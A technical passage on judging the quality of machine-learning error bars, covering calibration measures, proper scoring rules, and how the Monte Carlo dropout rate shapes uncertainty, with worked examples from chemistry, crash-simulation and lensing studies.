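Outliers can also distort the ENCE. In the QM9 data, a few very large errors occurred where the error bars were also large, so they all fell in the last bin. When there were few bins, this one bin raised the overall ENCE. Pernot found that the variance of the normalised errors in each bin, which should be 1, was less sensitive to such cases. Harris and colleagues recommend also plotting the individual errors against their predicted variances, because averaging can hide outliers.

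### Binning by error bar or by input

The ENCE normally sorts cases by the size of the error bar, but users usually care whether error bars are calibrated for each kind of input. Pernot calls calibration across error-bar sizes "consistency" and calibration across inputs "adaptivity". Consistency does not imply adaptivity, because cases with the same error bar can come from inputs with very different errors.

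The QM9 predictions show how much the two can differ. Their mean squared normalised error was 0.96, which Pernot considered satisfactory, and their average bias was practically zero. Pernot then divided the molecules into 100 equal bins in three ways, calculated the mean squared normalised error in each bin, and checked whether its 95% confidence interval contained 1. With perfect calibration, about 95 of the 100 intervals should contain 1.

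| Molecules sorted by | Bins whose interval contained 1 |
|---|---|
| Stated error bar | 86% |
| Molecular mass | 60% |
| Share of atoms other than carbon and hydrogen | 62% |

The model passed the usual tests, but its error bars were miscalibrated, mostly for lighter molecules. Below 120 daltons, the mean squared normalised error was often around 0.5, which means the error bars were about 1.4 times as large as they should have been.

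The ENCE formula works unchanged with bins based on any input, but choosing the sorting variable is difficult when the input is an image or a signal. Pernot suggests automatically compressing such inputs to a few numbers, or sorting by the predicted value. However, the predicted value may be strongly correlated with the error and produce patterns unrelated to the error bars. Pernot also advises using at least 100 cases per bin for the bootstrap intervals to be usable, and about 1,000 if the errors have heavy tails.

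### Why calibration is not enough

A model can pass nearly all these checks even if its error bars don't show which predictions are likely to have large errors. In the example with clean and noisy signals, an error bar of 2.24 for every case gives a mean squared normalised error of 1. Sorting by error bar cannot separate the two groups, so the ENCE is also zero apart from chance variation.

Levi and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest reporting the coefficient of variation of the error bars, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean. It is zero when all the error bars are the same. They prefer a higher value, but higher is better only if the error bars vary with the size of the errors. In one experiment they drew error bars at random between 1 and 10, which gives a coefficient of variation of about 0.47. The object detector, whose error bars were informative, had lower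 values, from 0.26 to 0.40.

They used those random error bars to criticise the calibration curve of Kuleshov and colleagues. After a correction fitted on 6,000 cases, the curve followed the diagonal almost perfectly, but the ENCE diagram clearly showed that the error bars were still unrelated to the errors.

Levi and colleagues also give a mathematical example in which the true values follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For each case, a forecaster draws an unrelated number w from the same Gaussian and predicts a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with extremely heavy tails, centred on 0 with width |w|. The true value divided by |w| follows a Cauchy distribution of width 1, because the true value and w are independent draws from the same Gaussian. A fraction p of the true values therefore falls below the forecaster's p-quantile, for every p. The forecaster is perfectly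 calibrated by this definition, even though it chooses its widths at random.

Sharpness, which calibration does not measure, is how narrow the error bars are, whether or not they are right. The usual measures are the average interval width and the average stated variance. Sharpness is not useful on its own, because error bars of zero width are the sharpest possible, however wrong the predictions are. But when two models are equally accurate and equally well calibrated, the sharper one is usually better at separating easy cases from hard ones.

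### Three scores that reward both

A proper scoring rule combines calibration, sharpness and accuracy in a single number. Lower is better in all three rules below.

**Negative log-likelihood** (NLL) is the Gaussian training loss applied to held-out data. Pernot writes its average as

$$\mathrm{NLL}=\frac{1}{2}\left(\overline{z^2}+\overline{\ln \sigma^2}+\ln 2\pi\right)$$

where the bars denote averages over the test set. The first term is the mean squared normalised error, and the second rewards sharpness. Because errors enter as squares, one error of ten error bars adds 50 to the score of that case. The value also depends on the units. Converting metres to centimetres adds ln 100, or 4.6, so the NLL is only useful for comparing models on the same data.

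**The continuous ranked probability score** (CRPS) compares two curves. One is the predicted cumulative distribution F, which gives the probability that the answer lies below each value. The other is a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the true value y. The score is the area under their squared difference:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left(F(t)-\mathbf{1}\{t\ge y\}\right)^2dt$$

For a Gaussian prediction this becomes

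$$\mathrm{CRPS}=\sigma\left[z\,(2\Phi(z)-1)+2\varphi(z)-\frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\right]$$

where φ is the standard bell curve and Φ its cumulative distribution. The score has the same units as the prediction, and for a model that gives a single number with no uncertainty it reduces to the absolute error. A prediction of 10 ± 2.1 scores 2.9 if the truth is 14, compared with 4 for a bare prediction of 10. Large errors count in proportion to their size instead of its square, so outliers do less damage than in the NLL.

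**The interval score**, or Winkler score, needs only the two ends of an interval, l and u. For a nominal level of 1 − α, it is the width plus a penalty for a miss:

$$\mathrm{IS}=(u-l)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\times(\text{distance from } y \text{ to the interval})$$

At the 90% level, α is 0.1 and the penalty is 20 for each unit of distance by which the interval misses the truth. An interval of width 4 that contains the truth scores 4. One of width 2 that misses by 0.2 scores 2 + 20 × 0.2 = 6, which is worse. Because of the factor 2/α, the expected score is best when the ends of the interval are the true α/2 and 1 − α/2 quantiles. Moving the upper end outwards by a small distance d adds d to the width and reduces the average penalty by (2/α) × d times the probability that the truth lies above that end. The two changes balance when that probability is α/2, which is 5% here.

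The two-group example shows how the scores differ from the calibration checks. These are the expected values on a very large test set with equal numbers of clean and noisy cases:

| Error bars for clean and noisy cases | Mean squared normalised error | ENCE | NLL | CRPS | 90% interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 (correct) | 1 | 0 | 1.97 | 1.13 | 8.3 |
| 2.24 for both | 1 | 0 | 2.22 | 1.21 | 10.5 |
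| 3 and 1 (reversed) | 4.6 | 133% | 3.75 | 1.39 | 17.6 |

Both calibration checks give the constant error bar full marks. All three scores put the informative error bars ahead of it.

A good score does not prove good calibration, however, because accuracy can make up for bad error bars. A model whose errors have a standard deviation of 1 but whose error bars are half that size has an expected CRPS of 0.61. This is lower, and therefore better, than the 0.68 of a perfectly calibrated model whose errors have a standard deviation of 1.2. The overconfident model may be the right choice for some purposes, but the user still needs to know that its error bars are too small.

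### Rank correlation between error bar and error

Sometimes a user only wants to know which predictions to distrust, for example to send the least certain tenth to a human expert. The natural check is Spearman's rank correlation, which is the correlation between the test cases' ranks by error bar and their ranks by absolute error. It is 1 if the two orders are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

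Multiplying every error bar by 100 leaves the rank correlation unchanged, so error bars that are far too large can have the same coefficient as correct ones. Even correct error bars should not be expected to reach a coefficient of 1, because they describe only the typical size of an error, and a case with a large error bar will often have a small error by chance. In the two-group example, the correct error bars of 1 and 3 have a rank correlation of only about 0.5 with the absolute errors. A low coefficient may therefore mean that the error bars are poor or that the cases differ little in difficulty.

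### When the measures disagree

In *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty*, Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2026) compared 13 measures, including coverage, the ENCE and the three scores above. They omitted rank correlation because it had been judged inferior to the calibration error of Kuleshov and colleagues in an earlier comparison. They trained deep ensembles of five networks on 16 real and 10 synthetic datasets, then ranked the datasets from best to worst on each measure.

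The measures fell into two main groups. The NLL, CRPS, interval score, plain prediction error and sharpness produced similar rankings. The ENCE and several coverage-based measures formed a second group, whose rankings agreed less closely. Correlations between the two groups ranged from strongly positive to moderately negative. On one real dataset, the model ranked high on the scores but last on the calibration measures.

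Wibbeke and colleagues treat these conflicts as inconsistency because they hold that a good model should score well on every measure. The conflicts are less surprising if the groups of measures assess different things. Across datasets, a proper score depends heavily on how predictable the data are, which is why the plain prediction error fell into the same group. On an easy dataset, a model can make small errors and still have error bars of the wrong size.

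In their next experiment, they applied four correction methods to the models for the real datasets and recorded every change of more than 3%. For nearly every combination of method and dataset, at least one measure improved while another got worse. A researcher could therefore present almost any correction as a success by choosing the measure after seeing the results.

To find out which measures to trust, they then took simulated predictions with perfect error bars and degraded them in four ways. When they cut all the error bars by 10%, most calibration measures detected the fault but the proper scores generally did not. This is because a proper score's expected value is lowest when the error bars are right and changes little near that minimum. For Gaussian errors, error bars that are 10% too small raise the expected CRPS by only 0.3% and the 95% interval score by about 2%, both below the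 3% threshold. The ENCE rises from near zero to 11%. Proper scores are therefore poor at detecting a small miscalibration, though such a fault also does little harm as measured by those scores.

Another of the four tests is harder to interpret. Wibbeke and colleagues multiplied all the predictions by 0.9 and counted any improvement in the CRPS as an error. But they had created the predictions by adding random noise to the true values, so the multiplication also shrank the noise. This lowers the mean squared error for any true value within about 4.4 error bars of zero. The predictions may therefore really have become better where the CRPS improved.

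In the most complex test, which distorted predictions and error bars by varying amounts, the NLL, the ENCE and the coverage width-based criterion were among the measures that most reliably detected the distortion. Wibbeke and colleagues recommend the ENCE, along with several other measures, as a practical choice for test sets of at least 500 to 1,000 cases. They describe it as having no settings to choose, although they had to choose the number of bins and used ten. Repeating the analysis with 7 and 15 bins did not substantially change how the measures behaved. This does not contradict Pernot, because rankings and relative changes can stay the same while the ENCE grows with the number of bins.

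The coverage width-based criterion was the most stable measure in their tests, but chance alone can double a model's score. The score equals the average interval width, scaled by the range of the data, as long as coverage reaches the nominal level. Just below that level the score doubles, and it rises steeply as coverage falls further. A perfectly calibrated model with 95% intervals has roughly an even chance of measured coverage below 95%.

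The blood-pressure study by Bench and colleagues shows the same conflict in a practical choice between methods. These are its results for systolic pressure with the larger of its two networks, when the test patients also appeared in the training data:

| Method | Average error (mmHg) | CRPS (mmHg) | Coverage of the 68.3% interval | ENCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 8.4 | 5.99 | 74% | 6.2% |
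| Quantile regression, rescaled | 9.4 | 6.71 | 71% | 2.7% |
| Predicted variance with conformal correction | 9.3 | 6.62 | 68% | 7.3% |

Each of the three methods does best on one criterion. Dropout has the best CRPS, largely because its predictions are the most accurate. The conformal correction gives almost exactly the right average coverage but has the worst ENCE, so its error bars are still the wrong size in parts of their range. Plots of individual errors against error bars showed poor reliability at small scale for every method Bench and colleagues examined.

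They recommend first deciding whether the user needs an interval, a variance or something else, then choosing measures that suit that form and calculating them overall, within bins and within groups of inputs. They then recommend selecting the method that best balances those results against accuracy. This is more demanding than Wibbeke and colleagues' preference for the ENCE, but it fits the QM9 results better, since an ENCE sorted by error bar would have missed most of the problem with light molecules.

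### Which check answers which question

| Question | Suitable check | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Are the error bars the right size on average? | Mean squared normalised error, or 95% coverage if the tails are heavy | Faults that cancel out between groups |
| Are small and large error bars both the right size? | ENCE with its reliability diagram and a stated number of bins | A constant error bar, and faults tied to the input |
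| Are they right for a particular kind of input? | Mean squared normalised error or coverage, in bins based on that input | Kinds of input that nobody thought to test |
| How narrow are they? | Average interval width or stated variance | Whether they are right |
| Which model gives the better forecasts on the same data? | CRPS, NLL or interval score | Whether the advantage comes from accuracy or from the error bars |
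| Do larger error bars go with larger errors? | Rank correlation | The scale of the error bars |

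## What the dropout rate does to the error bars

For a network with a single linear output, a short formula gives the exact relationship between the dropout rate and the spread of predictions across repeated passes.

### The variance of one linear output

Suppose the output is a sum of contributions c₁ to c_K, each the value of one unit multiplied by its weight. Dropout sets each contribution to zero with probability p. Most software multiplies the surviving contributions by 1/(1 − p), which keeps the average output the same (Amouzou and Lee, 2026, *A Cubing Strategy for Identifying Stable Hyperparameter Regions for Uncertainty Quantification*). At a rate of 10%, a contribution of 1 becomes 0 in a tenth of the passes and about 1.11 in the rest, so it still averages 1.

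The mean square of a rescaled contribution is (1 − p) × c²/(1 − p)², or c²/(1 − p). Subtracting the squared mean, c², leaves a variance of c² × p/(1 − p). Units drop out independently, so their variances add:

$$\mathrm{Var}(f)=\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_{k=1}^{K}c_k^2$$

If the squared contributions add up to 4, the spread is:

| Dropout rate | p/(1 − p) | Variance across passes | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
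| 3% | 0.031 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| 10% | 0.111 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| 50% | 1 | 4 | 2 |

The sum of squares depends on how the network divides its prediction among the units. Four units that contribute 1 each give an output of 4 and a sum of squares of 4. A hundred units that contribute 0.04 each give the same output but a sum of squares of only 0.16, which lowers the spread at the 10% rate from 0.67 to 0.13. Contributions that partly cancel raise the spread. Two units that contribute 10 and −6 also give an output of 4, but with a spread of 3.9. Two networks can therefore make the same prediction at the same dropout rate and have very different error bars.

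### Why the formula is only a guide

The formula holds the contributions fixed, which is correct if someone changes the rate in a finished network. Usually people retrain the network at each rate, which also changes the weights. The squared error averaged over passes equals the squared error of the average prediction plus the variance of the passes, so training can lower the loss by shrinking the contributions. In the four-unit example with a true value of 4, the loss at a 50% rate is lowest when each unit contributes 0.8. The average prediction then drops to 3.2, and the spread drops from 2 to 1.6. At a 10% rate, the spread drops only from 0.67 to 0.65. Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, derive this shrinkage for any number of equal units and note that its effect on the prediction is negligible in a large network.

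Larger networks can adapt more than this. *Uncertainty Quality* compares networks trained on carbon dioxide records at dropout rates of 10% and 20%. With fixed contributions, the spread would be 1.5 times as large at 20% as at 10%. It was larger at 20% early in training, but the two spreads were almost indistinguishable once the networks had converged.

Dropout in one layer also changes the values that the next layer receives. If a contribution passes through dropout in two layers, the factor in front of c² is 1/(1 − p)² − 1, which is 3 at a 50% rate, compared with 1 for a single layer. When the input is a single number, applying dropout to it at a 50% rate removes the whole input in half the passes, so *Uncertainty Quality* sets the first layer's rate to zero for its one-dimensional examples.

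The 2023 tutorial *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* found that the error bars from Monte Carlo dropout were unstable when the dropout rate, the length of training or the number of trainable parameters changed. The formula can help in choosing which rates to try, but the spread at each rate has to be measured on a network trained at that rate.

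### The Bayesian reading of the rate

In their Bayesian derivation of dropout, Gal and Ghahramani approximate the posterior, the distribution over weights given the training data, with a simpler distribution. In this approximation, each unit's outgoing weights are all zero with probability p, the dropout rate, and otherwise have their learned values. Training adjusts the learned values to bring the approximation as close as possible to the posterior, but the dropout rate limits which distributions it can reach. At a rate of 5%, for example, training cannot produce an approximation in which units are dropped half the time.

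The derivation also links the rate to three other quantities:

$$\tau=\frac{(1-p)\,l^2}{2N\lambda}$$

Here τ is the noise precision (one divided by the noise variance), N is the number of training examples, and λ is the weight decay, the strength of a penalty on large weights. The prior length-scale l is an assumption about how smooth the function is, and a larger l means a smoother function.

With N = 1,000, λ = 0.0001, l = 1 and a dropout rate of 10%, the precision is 4.5, which means a noise standard deviation of 0.47. Raising the dropout rate to 50% increases the implied standard deviation to 0.63. Doubling the data at the 10% rate increases it to 0.67, although extra data cannot make the measurements noisier. Someone who doubles the data should therefore halve the weight decay, which keeps the implied standard deviation at 0.47.

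This identity matters most for the original method, which uses one noise level for all inputs. A network that outputs its own variance doesn't need the identity to set the noise, but weight decay still affects the spread because it shrinks the contributions. Amouzou and Lee criticise the habit of tuning the dropout rate while leaving weight decay fixed, and cite a later warning by de Mathelin and colleagues that a poor choice of weight decay can make predictions overconfident.

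Some papers use p for the dropout rate and others for the keep rate, so readers who take these formulas from the literature need to check which is meant. Gal and Ghahramani use p for the keep rate, so their version of the identity has p in place of 1 − p. *Uncertainty Quality* uses p for the dropout rate. *Deep Insights*, another chapter of Gal's thesis, uses it for the keep rate in its analysis and for the dropout rate in its experiments. For a dropout rate of 5%, confusing the two rates changes p/(1 − p) from 0.053 to 19 and the spread in the four-unit example from 0.46 to 8.7.

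### The objection that the spread does not shrink

Ian Osband argued in 2016 that the spread from dropout is not uncertainty about the model at all. Verdoja and Kyrki later corrected and extended the argument, which runs as follows:

1. A measure of epistemic uncertainty should approach zero as relevant data accumulate.
2. Once the dropout rate is fixed, the spread for a given input depends only on the trained weights.
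3. Training minimises the average loss, and more data from the same source hardly change that average. The weights settle at values other than zero, because the network needs them to make predictions.
4. The spread therefore settles above zero, however much data there is.
5. A quantity that behaves like this does not measure uncertainty about the model.

*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) includes a lemma that makes the third step exact for one case. If every training example appears a thousand times instead of once, the average loss doesn't change, so neither do the best weights or the spread. A Bayesian who treated the copies as new observations would become far more certain. Osband and colleagues call the lemma "somewhat contrived", and it assumes that the weight decay stays fixed, whereas the Bayesian identity would reduce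 it as the data grow. Reducing the weight decay would not fix dropout in the linear example, because weaker decay lets the contributions grow, which increases the spread.

Verdoja and Kyrki tested the argument on a linear network with 500 units and no bias term (a constant added to the output). They trained it to predict a single value, 10, from 3,200 noisy labels.

| Dropout rate | Standard deviation of the label noise | Variance across passes, from theory | Variance across passes, measured |
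|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 0.050 | 0.058 |
| 20% | 10 | 0.050 | 0.076 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.199 | 0.214 |
| 50% | 10 | 0.199 | 0.249 |

Multiplying the noise variance by a hundred raised the measured variance by less than a third, while changing the dropout rate more than tripled it. At the 20% dropout rate, the theoretical standard deviation is 0.22. The standard error of a mean of 3,200 labels is 0.18 with the large noise and 0.018 with the small noise, so this rate gives roughly the right uncertainty for the noisier dataset and overstates it more than twelvefold for the other.

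In this network the spread is also proportional to the predicted value. A constant of 100 would have ten times the spread of a constant of 10, even if the data determined both equally well. Verdoja and Kyrki saw the same pattern in deeper, non-linear networks without a bias on the output. When they added a bias and trained on a noisy constant, training drove the weights to zero and the bias to the constant, and the spread disappeared.

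The argument proves only that, at a fixed dropout rate, the spread need not shrink as the training data grows. It may still shrink, as the epistemic variance did in Kendall and Gal's depth network. The linear result about noise does not always carry over to non-linear networks either. In a small non-linear network with 50 training points and a fixed dropout rate of 15%, Djupskås and colleagues found that raising the noise from 0.05 to 0.2 clearly widened the dropout intervals.

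### Learning the rate from the data

Defenders of dropout can accept these criticisms of a fixed rate and reply that the rate should be fitted to the data. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) argue in *Concrete Dropout* that good error bars require this. *Deep Insights* proves that in linear regression the best rate approaches zero as the amount of data grows without limit.

With a single input and dropout rate p, the best weight explains only a fraction 1 − p of the mean squared label that ordinary regression would explain. If ordinary regression would explain 80%, a 50% dropout rate reduces this to 40%. The Bayesian objective contains a reward for randomness, which can outweigh the loss when there is little data but matters less as data accumulate.

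A grid search over rates requires a new network for each candidate. Concrete dropout instead learns the rate by gradient descent in one training run. The obstacle is that ordinary dropout is an abrupt switch. A computer can implement it by drawing a random number u between 0 and 1 and removing the unit if u is greater than 1 − p. A tiny change in p usually has no effect on the result, so there is no useful gradient. Concrete dropout replaces the switch with a steep but smooth curve:

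$$z=\mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\frac{1}{t}\left[\log\frac{p}{1-p}+\log\frac{u}{1-u}\right]\right)$$

The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and z is the share of the unit's value to remove. The temperature t, set to 0.1, controls how steeply z rises from 0 to 1 as u increases. At a dropout rate p of 10%, a draw of u = 0.5 gives a z of almost 0, u = 0.9 gives 0.5, and u = 0.95 gives 0.999. Nearly all units are therefore kept or removed almost entirely, but z now changes smoothly with p.

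Dropout makes the training data harder to fit, so gradient descent on the ordinary loss would tend to push the rate to zero. The Bayesian derivation supplies a counterweight. For a layer with K inputs and weights M, the objective adds

$$\frac{1}{N}\left[\frac{l^2(1-p)}{2}\lVert M\rVert^2-K\,H(p)\right],\qquad H(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$$

The first term is weight decay. H(p) is the entropy of the on-off choice. It is zero when p is zero and reaches its maximum of 0.69 when p is 50%, so subtracting it rewards dropout rates near 50%. For a layer with 1,024 inputs, the largest reward is 71 with ten training examples and 0.07 with 10,000. The average misfit to the data does not shrink in this way, so as training examples are added, it gradually outweighs the reward and the dropout rate falls.

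Gal and colleagues tested this on points scattered around a straight line with a noise standard deviation of 1, using a network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units. The learned rates fell from near 50% in every layer with ten points to between 20% and 40% with 10,000. The epistemic uncertainty also fell, and the estimated noise approached its true value. On nine standard regression datasets, the learned rates gave a better test log-likelihood than hand-tuned dropout on four and a slightly or clearly worse one on the other five.

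### Why a learned rate can still be wrong

A spread that shrinks must also shrink at the right speed. Osband and colleagues note that concrete dropout comes with no guarantee on its rate of convergence or on its error compared with exact Bayesian inference. The 500-unit network shows how large the error can be. If the noise has a known standard deviation of 1, and the very small weight penalty is ignored, minimising the concrete dropout objective gives:

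| Training labels | Best dropout rate | Spread across passes | Actual standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,200 | 24.5% | 0.25 | 0.018 |
| 32,000 | 0.16% | 0.018 | 0.0056 |
| 100,000 | 0.0000002% | 0.00002 | 0.0032 |

The spread starts fourteen times too large and ends up more than a hundred times too small. For large datasets, the best rate falls roughly exponentially with the number of labels, while the standard error falls only as the inverse square root of that number. Real networks have many layers with separate rates and need not behave this badly, but the example shows that meeting Osband's first premise does not make the spread correct.

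Choosing the dropout rate by the training objective can also give the wrong rate. *Deep Insights* compares the objective with the test log-likelihood for dropout rates from zero to 75%. With an assumed noise precision of 20 or 50, the two agreed well. With a precision of 10, the objective was better at a 50% rate than with no dropout, but the test log-likelihood was worse. The two agreed again with a thousand times as much data. One explanation in the chapter is that the objective is only a bound on the quantity of interest, and the bound may be too loose to rank the rates.

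Concrete dropout also keeps dropout's basic structure. It learns one rate per layer instead of a separate distribution for each weight (Xu, Arias-Londoño and Godino-Llorente, 2026, *Confidence—Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis*).

### Gaps in the data and inputs beyond them

Another objection is that the spread may not grow where there are no data, whatever the dropout rate. For a network with one hidden layer of rectified linear units (ReLUs) and dropout on those units, this follows from the variance formula. Each unit's contribution is zero on one side of a threshold and changes linearly on the other, so its square is a convex curve, one that never bulges upwards. A sum of convex curves is also convex, so the variance between any two inputs cannot exceed the larger of its values at those inputs, and halfway between them it is at most the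 average of the two values.

Epistemic uncertainty should do the opposite in a gap between two groups of training points. The proof holds for every set of weights and every dropout rate, so learning the rate does not help.

The proof does not cover deeper networks. Their variance can rise in a gap in the data, but training may not produce such a rise. Djupskås and colleagues used networks with two hidden layers, and the intervals did not widen in the gap. The intervals did widen when the researchers combined dropout networks trained from different random starting weights, because their predictions differed most where there was no data. Combining networks loses the main advantage of Monte Carlo dropout, which is that it needs only one trained network.

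Beyond the edge of the data, the spread depends on the choice of non-linear function. The contribution of an active ReLU keeps growing as the input moves away, so the spread can grow with it, whereas tanh levels off and so does the spread. This fits the carbon dioxide results of Gal and Ghahramani, in which only the ReLU network's spread kept widening. With either function, the spread follows the size of the contributions, which is an unreliable guide to how unfamiliar an input is. The tutorial *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* reports that Monte Carlo dropout consistently had difficulty detecting inputs unlike the training data.

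### Learned rates and an ensemble in a crash simulation

Deep ensembles, the usual alternative when dropout's error bars are in doubt, can also fail. Chavare (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, compared the two methods on a simulated steel bumper beam hitting a barrier. The networks predicted how the beam deforms over 101 time steps from the thicknesses of its two steel parts. Chavare trained one network with concrete dropout and an ensemble of ten without dropout on the same 85 simulations, then tested both methods on five others. The intervals extended two standard deviations on each side, so their nominal level was about 95%. Coverage was the share of time steps at which the interval contained the simulated displacement of one point on the front of the beam.

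| | Learned dropout, 50 passes | Ensemble of ten networks |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction error | 4.50% | 2.89% |
| Coverage | 100% | 42.2% |
| Average width of the interval | 13.75 mm | 7.65 mm |
| Networks trained | 1 | 10 |

The ensemble made better predictions but was severely overconfident. In two of the test runs, its intervals covered only 5% and 6% of the time steps. Nine of its ten networks had converged to almost the same solution and shared an error, so the spread of their predictions did not reflect it.

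Chavare calls the dropout intervals well calibrated and conservative, but five runs are too few to establish that they are well calibrated. The time steps within a run are not independent, like the segments from one blood-pressure patient, so the test is closer to having five independent cases than 505. If each run counted as one case that the intervals either cover or miss, a method with a true coverage of only 70% would still cover all five about 17% of the time.

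The study describes its error bars as free of hand-tuned settings, but its objective gives the entropy term a preset weight of 0.001. In the original method, that weight depends on the size of the layer and the amount of data. The 25 learned dropout rates all started at 10% and ended nearby, between 7.8% and 14.3%. The study does not report results for other weights or starting values.

The individual runs are also relevant to the objection about unfamiliar inputs. In three of the five runs, one steel part was thicker than 2.6 mm, the maximum the study gives for its simulations. Dropout's prediction errors were larger in these three runs (4.9% to 5.5%) than in the other two (3.4% and 3.8%), but its intervals were no wider on average (14.0 mm compared with 14.4 mm). The ensemble's intervals widened from about 3 mm to 11 mm, mainly because of its one poorly trained network, but still covered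 only about two-thirds of the time steps.

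## Choosing the dropout rate on a validation set

Researchers can try several dropout rates and measure which one gives error bars of the right size, instead of deriving the rate from theory or learning it during training. Perreault Levasseur and colleagues argued for this approach in 2017, after using coverage to tune the dropout rate of their lensing network. The method needs labelled data and enough computing time to train several networks.

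### The procedure

1. Fix the other settings, such as the learning rate and the batch size.
2. List candidate dropout rates. Space them by ratio (0.1%, 0.3%, 1%, 3%) instead of in equal steps, because the rates that work range from a few thousandths of a percent to more than 10%.
3. Train one network per candidate.
4. Run every validation case through each network many times with dropout on, and add a random draw from the predicted noise to each pass's output.
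5. From the samples for each case, construct intervals at the 68.3%, 95.5% and 99.7% levels. For a bell curve these correspond to one, two and three standard deviations.
6. Calculate the coverage at each level, separately for each output.
7. Keep the rate whose coverage comes closest to the nominal levels, and measure its coverage again on the test set.

The candidate dropout rates should span a wide enough range that coverage is too low at the lowest rate and too high at the highest. If coverage is too high even with dropout almost off, the predicted noise is probably too large. Changing the dropout rate is unlikely to fix this, because dropout only adds variance.

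"Closest" needs a definition when there are three levels. With 1,000 validation cases, the standard error of the coverage is about 1.5 percentage points at the 68.3% level but only 0.2 at the 99.7% level. A one-point gap could therefore easily be chance at the 68.3% level but is unlikely to be at the 99.7% level. Adding up the raw gaps gives most of the weight to the 68.3% level, while dividing each gap by its standard error first gives more weight to the tails. The astronomy studies below give no formula for this step.

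The number of passes limits how accurate the ends of the widest interval can be. With 2,000 passes, about six samples lie outside the 99.7% interval. With 500, only one or two do, so the interval's ends depend heavily on how the researchers smooth the samples.

A wide range of dropout rates may also give similar coverage. In the earlier prediction of 10 ± 2.1, the predicted noise had a variance of 4, and the variance across passes added 0.5. Suppose the real squared error averages 4.5 and the variance across passes is proportional to the dropout rate, which is nearly true at low rates if the weights stay the same.

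| Dropout rate | Total variance | Coverage of the 68.3% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 4 | 65.4% |
| Half the right rate | 4.25 | 66.9% |
| The right rate | 4.5 | 68.3% |
| Twice the right rate | 5 | 70.8% |
| Four times the right rate | 6 | 75.2% |

With 200 validation cases, the standard error is 3.3 points, so none of the first four rows would differ clearly from the nominal level.

### Likelihood and interval score as alternatives

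Gal and Ghahramani picked their constant noise level by the likelihood of held-out data, and the same score can rank dropout rates. For one case with true value y, it is the negative logarithm of the density that the T passes together assign to y:

$$-\log\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathcal{N}(y;\,\mu_t,\sigma_t^2)\right)$$

The average over dropout passes has to be taken inside the logarithm. An easy mistake is to average the training loss over passes on the validation set, which takes the logarithm separately for each pass and counts the spread between passes purely as error. Suppose the real squared error is 5 and the network predicts a noise variance of 4, so the ideal spread has a variance of 1. Adding this spread improves the negative log-likelihood slightly, from 1.32 to 1.30 (leaving out the constant and treating the combined distribution as Gaussian), but worsens the pass-by-pass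 loss from 1.32 to 1.44. Tuning on the pass-by-pass loss therefore tends to select too low a dropout rate.

Another option is to keep the rate with the lowest average interval score on the validation set.

These scores can lead to a different choice from coverage when the candidates differ in accuracy. In the following example, the higher dropout rate gives worse predictions but error bars of exactly the right size:

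| | Lower rate | Higher rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the errors | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Error bar | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Coverage of the 68.3% interval | 63.2% | 68.3% |
| Negative log-likelihood | 1.43 | 1.68 |
| 95% interval score | 4.78 | 6.08 |

Choosing by coverage alone would favor the higher dropout rate, but both scores are better at the lower one. The lower rate is the better choice here because its error bars can be corrected after training by widening them 11%, whereas the accuracy lost at the higher rate can't be recovered. Anyone who tunes by coverage should therefore also report the prediction error at each rate. Perreault Levasseur and colleagues compare their rates only on coverage.

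The criteria can also lead to different choices when the errors are not Gaussian. In the earlier mixture of clean and noisy signals, a single error bar of 1.77 gives the right coverage at the 68.3% level, while the likelihood is best at 2.24 and the 95% interval score is best at 2.52. Since a higher dropout rate usually widens the error bars, the three criteria could lead to three different rates on the same validation data.

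### The 2017 lensing study

Perreault Levasseur and colleagues used AlexNet, an image-recognition network, with dropout before every weight layer and no weight decay. They trained it at dropout rates of 20%, 10%, 3% and 1%. They then ran 1,000 new simulated images through each network 2,000 times and took the highest-density regions of the samples as intervals.

At dropout rates of 20% and 10% the error bars were too wide, and at 1% they were slightly too narrow. At 3%, coverage averaged over the eight outputs was close to nominal, so they kept that rate. Its results for each output were:

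| Quantity | 68.3% level | 95.5% level | 99.7% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the ring (Einstein radius) | 74.8% | 95.5% | 99.3% |
| Position of the lens, x | 73.3% | 97.0% | 99.3% |
| Position of the lens, y | 71.9% | 97.5% | 99.4% |
| Magnification | 66.5% | 94.4% | 99.5% |
| Ellipticity of the lens, x | 62.3% | 93.8% | 99.1% |
| Ellipticity of the lens, y | 62.2% | 93.6% | 99.0% |
| Shear from surrounding mass, x | 62.0% | 93.3% | 99.2% |
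| Shear from surrounding mass, y | 62.5% | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Average | 66.9% | 94.8% | 99.2% |

At the 68.3% level, coverage ranges from 62.0% to 74.8% across the outputs, which the average does not show. Sampling error cannot explain this spread, since both extremes are more than four standard errors from the nominal level. The x and y components of each quantity also have similar coverage, as one would expect if the differences come from the quantities themselves. At the 99.7% level, coverage is too low for all eight outputs. On average the intervals miss 0.8% of the true values instead of 0.3%, so the real errors have heavier tails than the network predicts.

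Perreault Levasseur and colleagues consider these figures close enough to nominal for most practical purposes. They also checked whether the error bars adapt to the noise in an image. For the size of the ring, 68.3% intervals covered 74.7% of cases in the cleanest images, where the signal was 100 times the noise, and 71.0% in the noisiest, where it was 10 times the noise. Coverage changed by less than four points across this tenfold range in signal-to-noise ratio, which is good evidence of calibration across noise levels, at least for one output. It is weaker evidence for the tuned dropout rate, because the study does not describe a separate set of images for choosing it.

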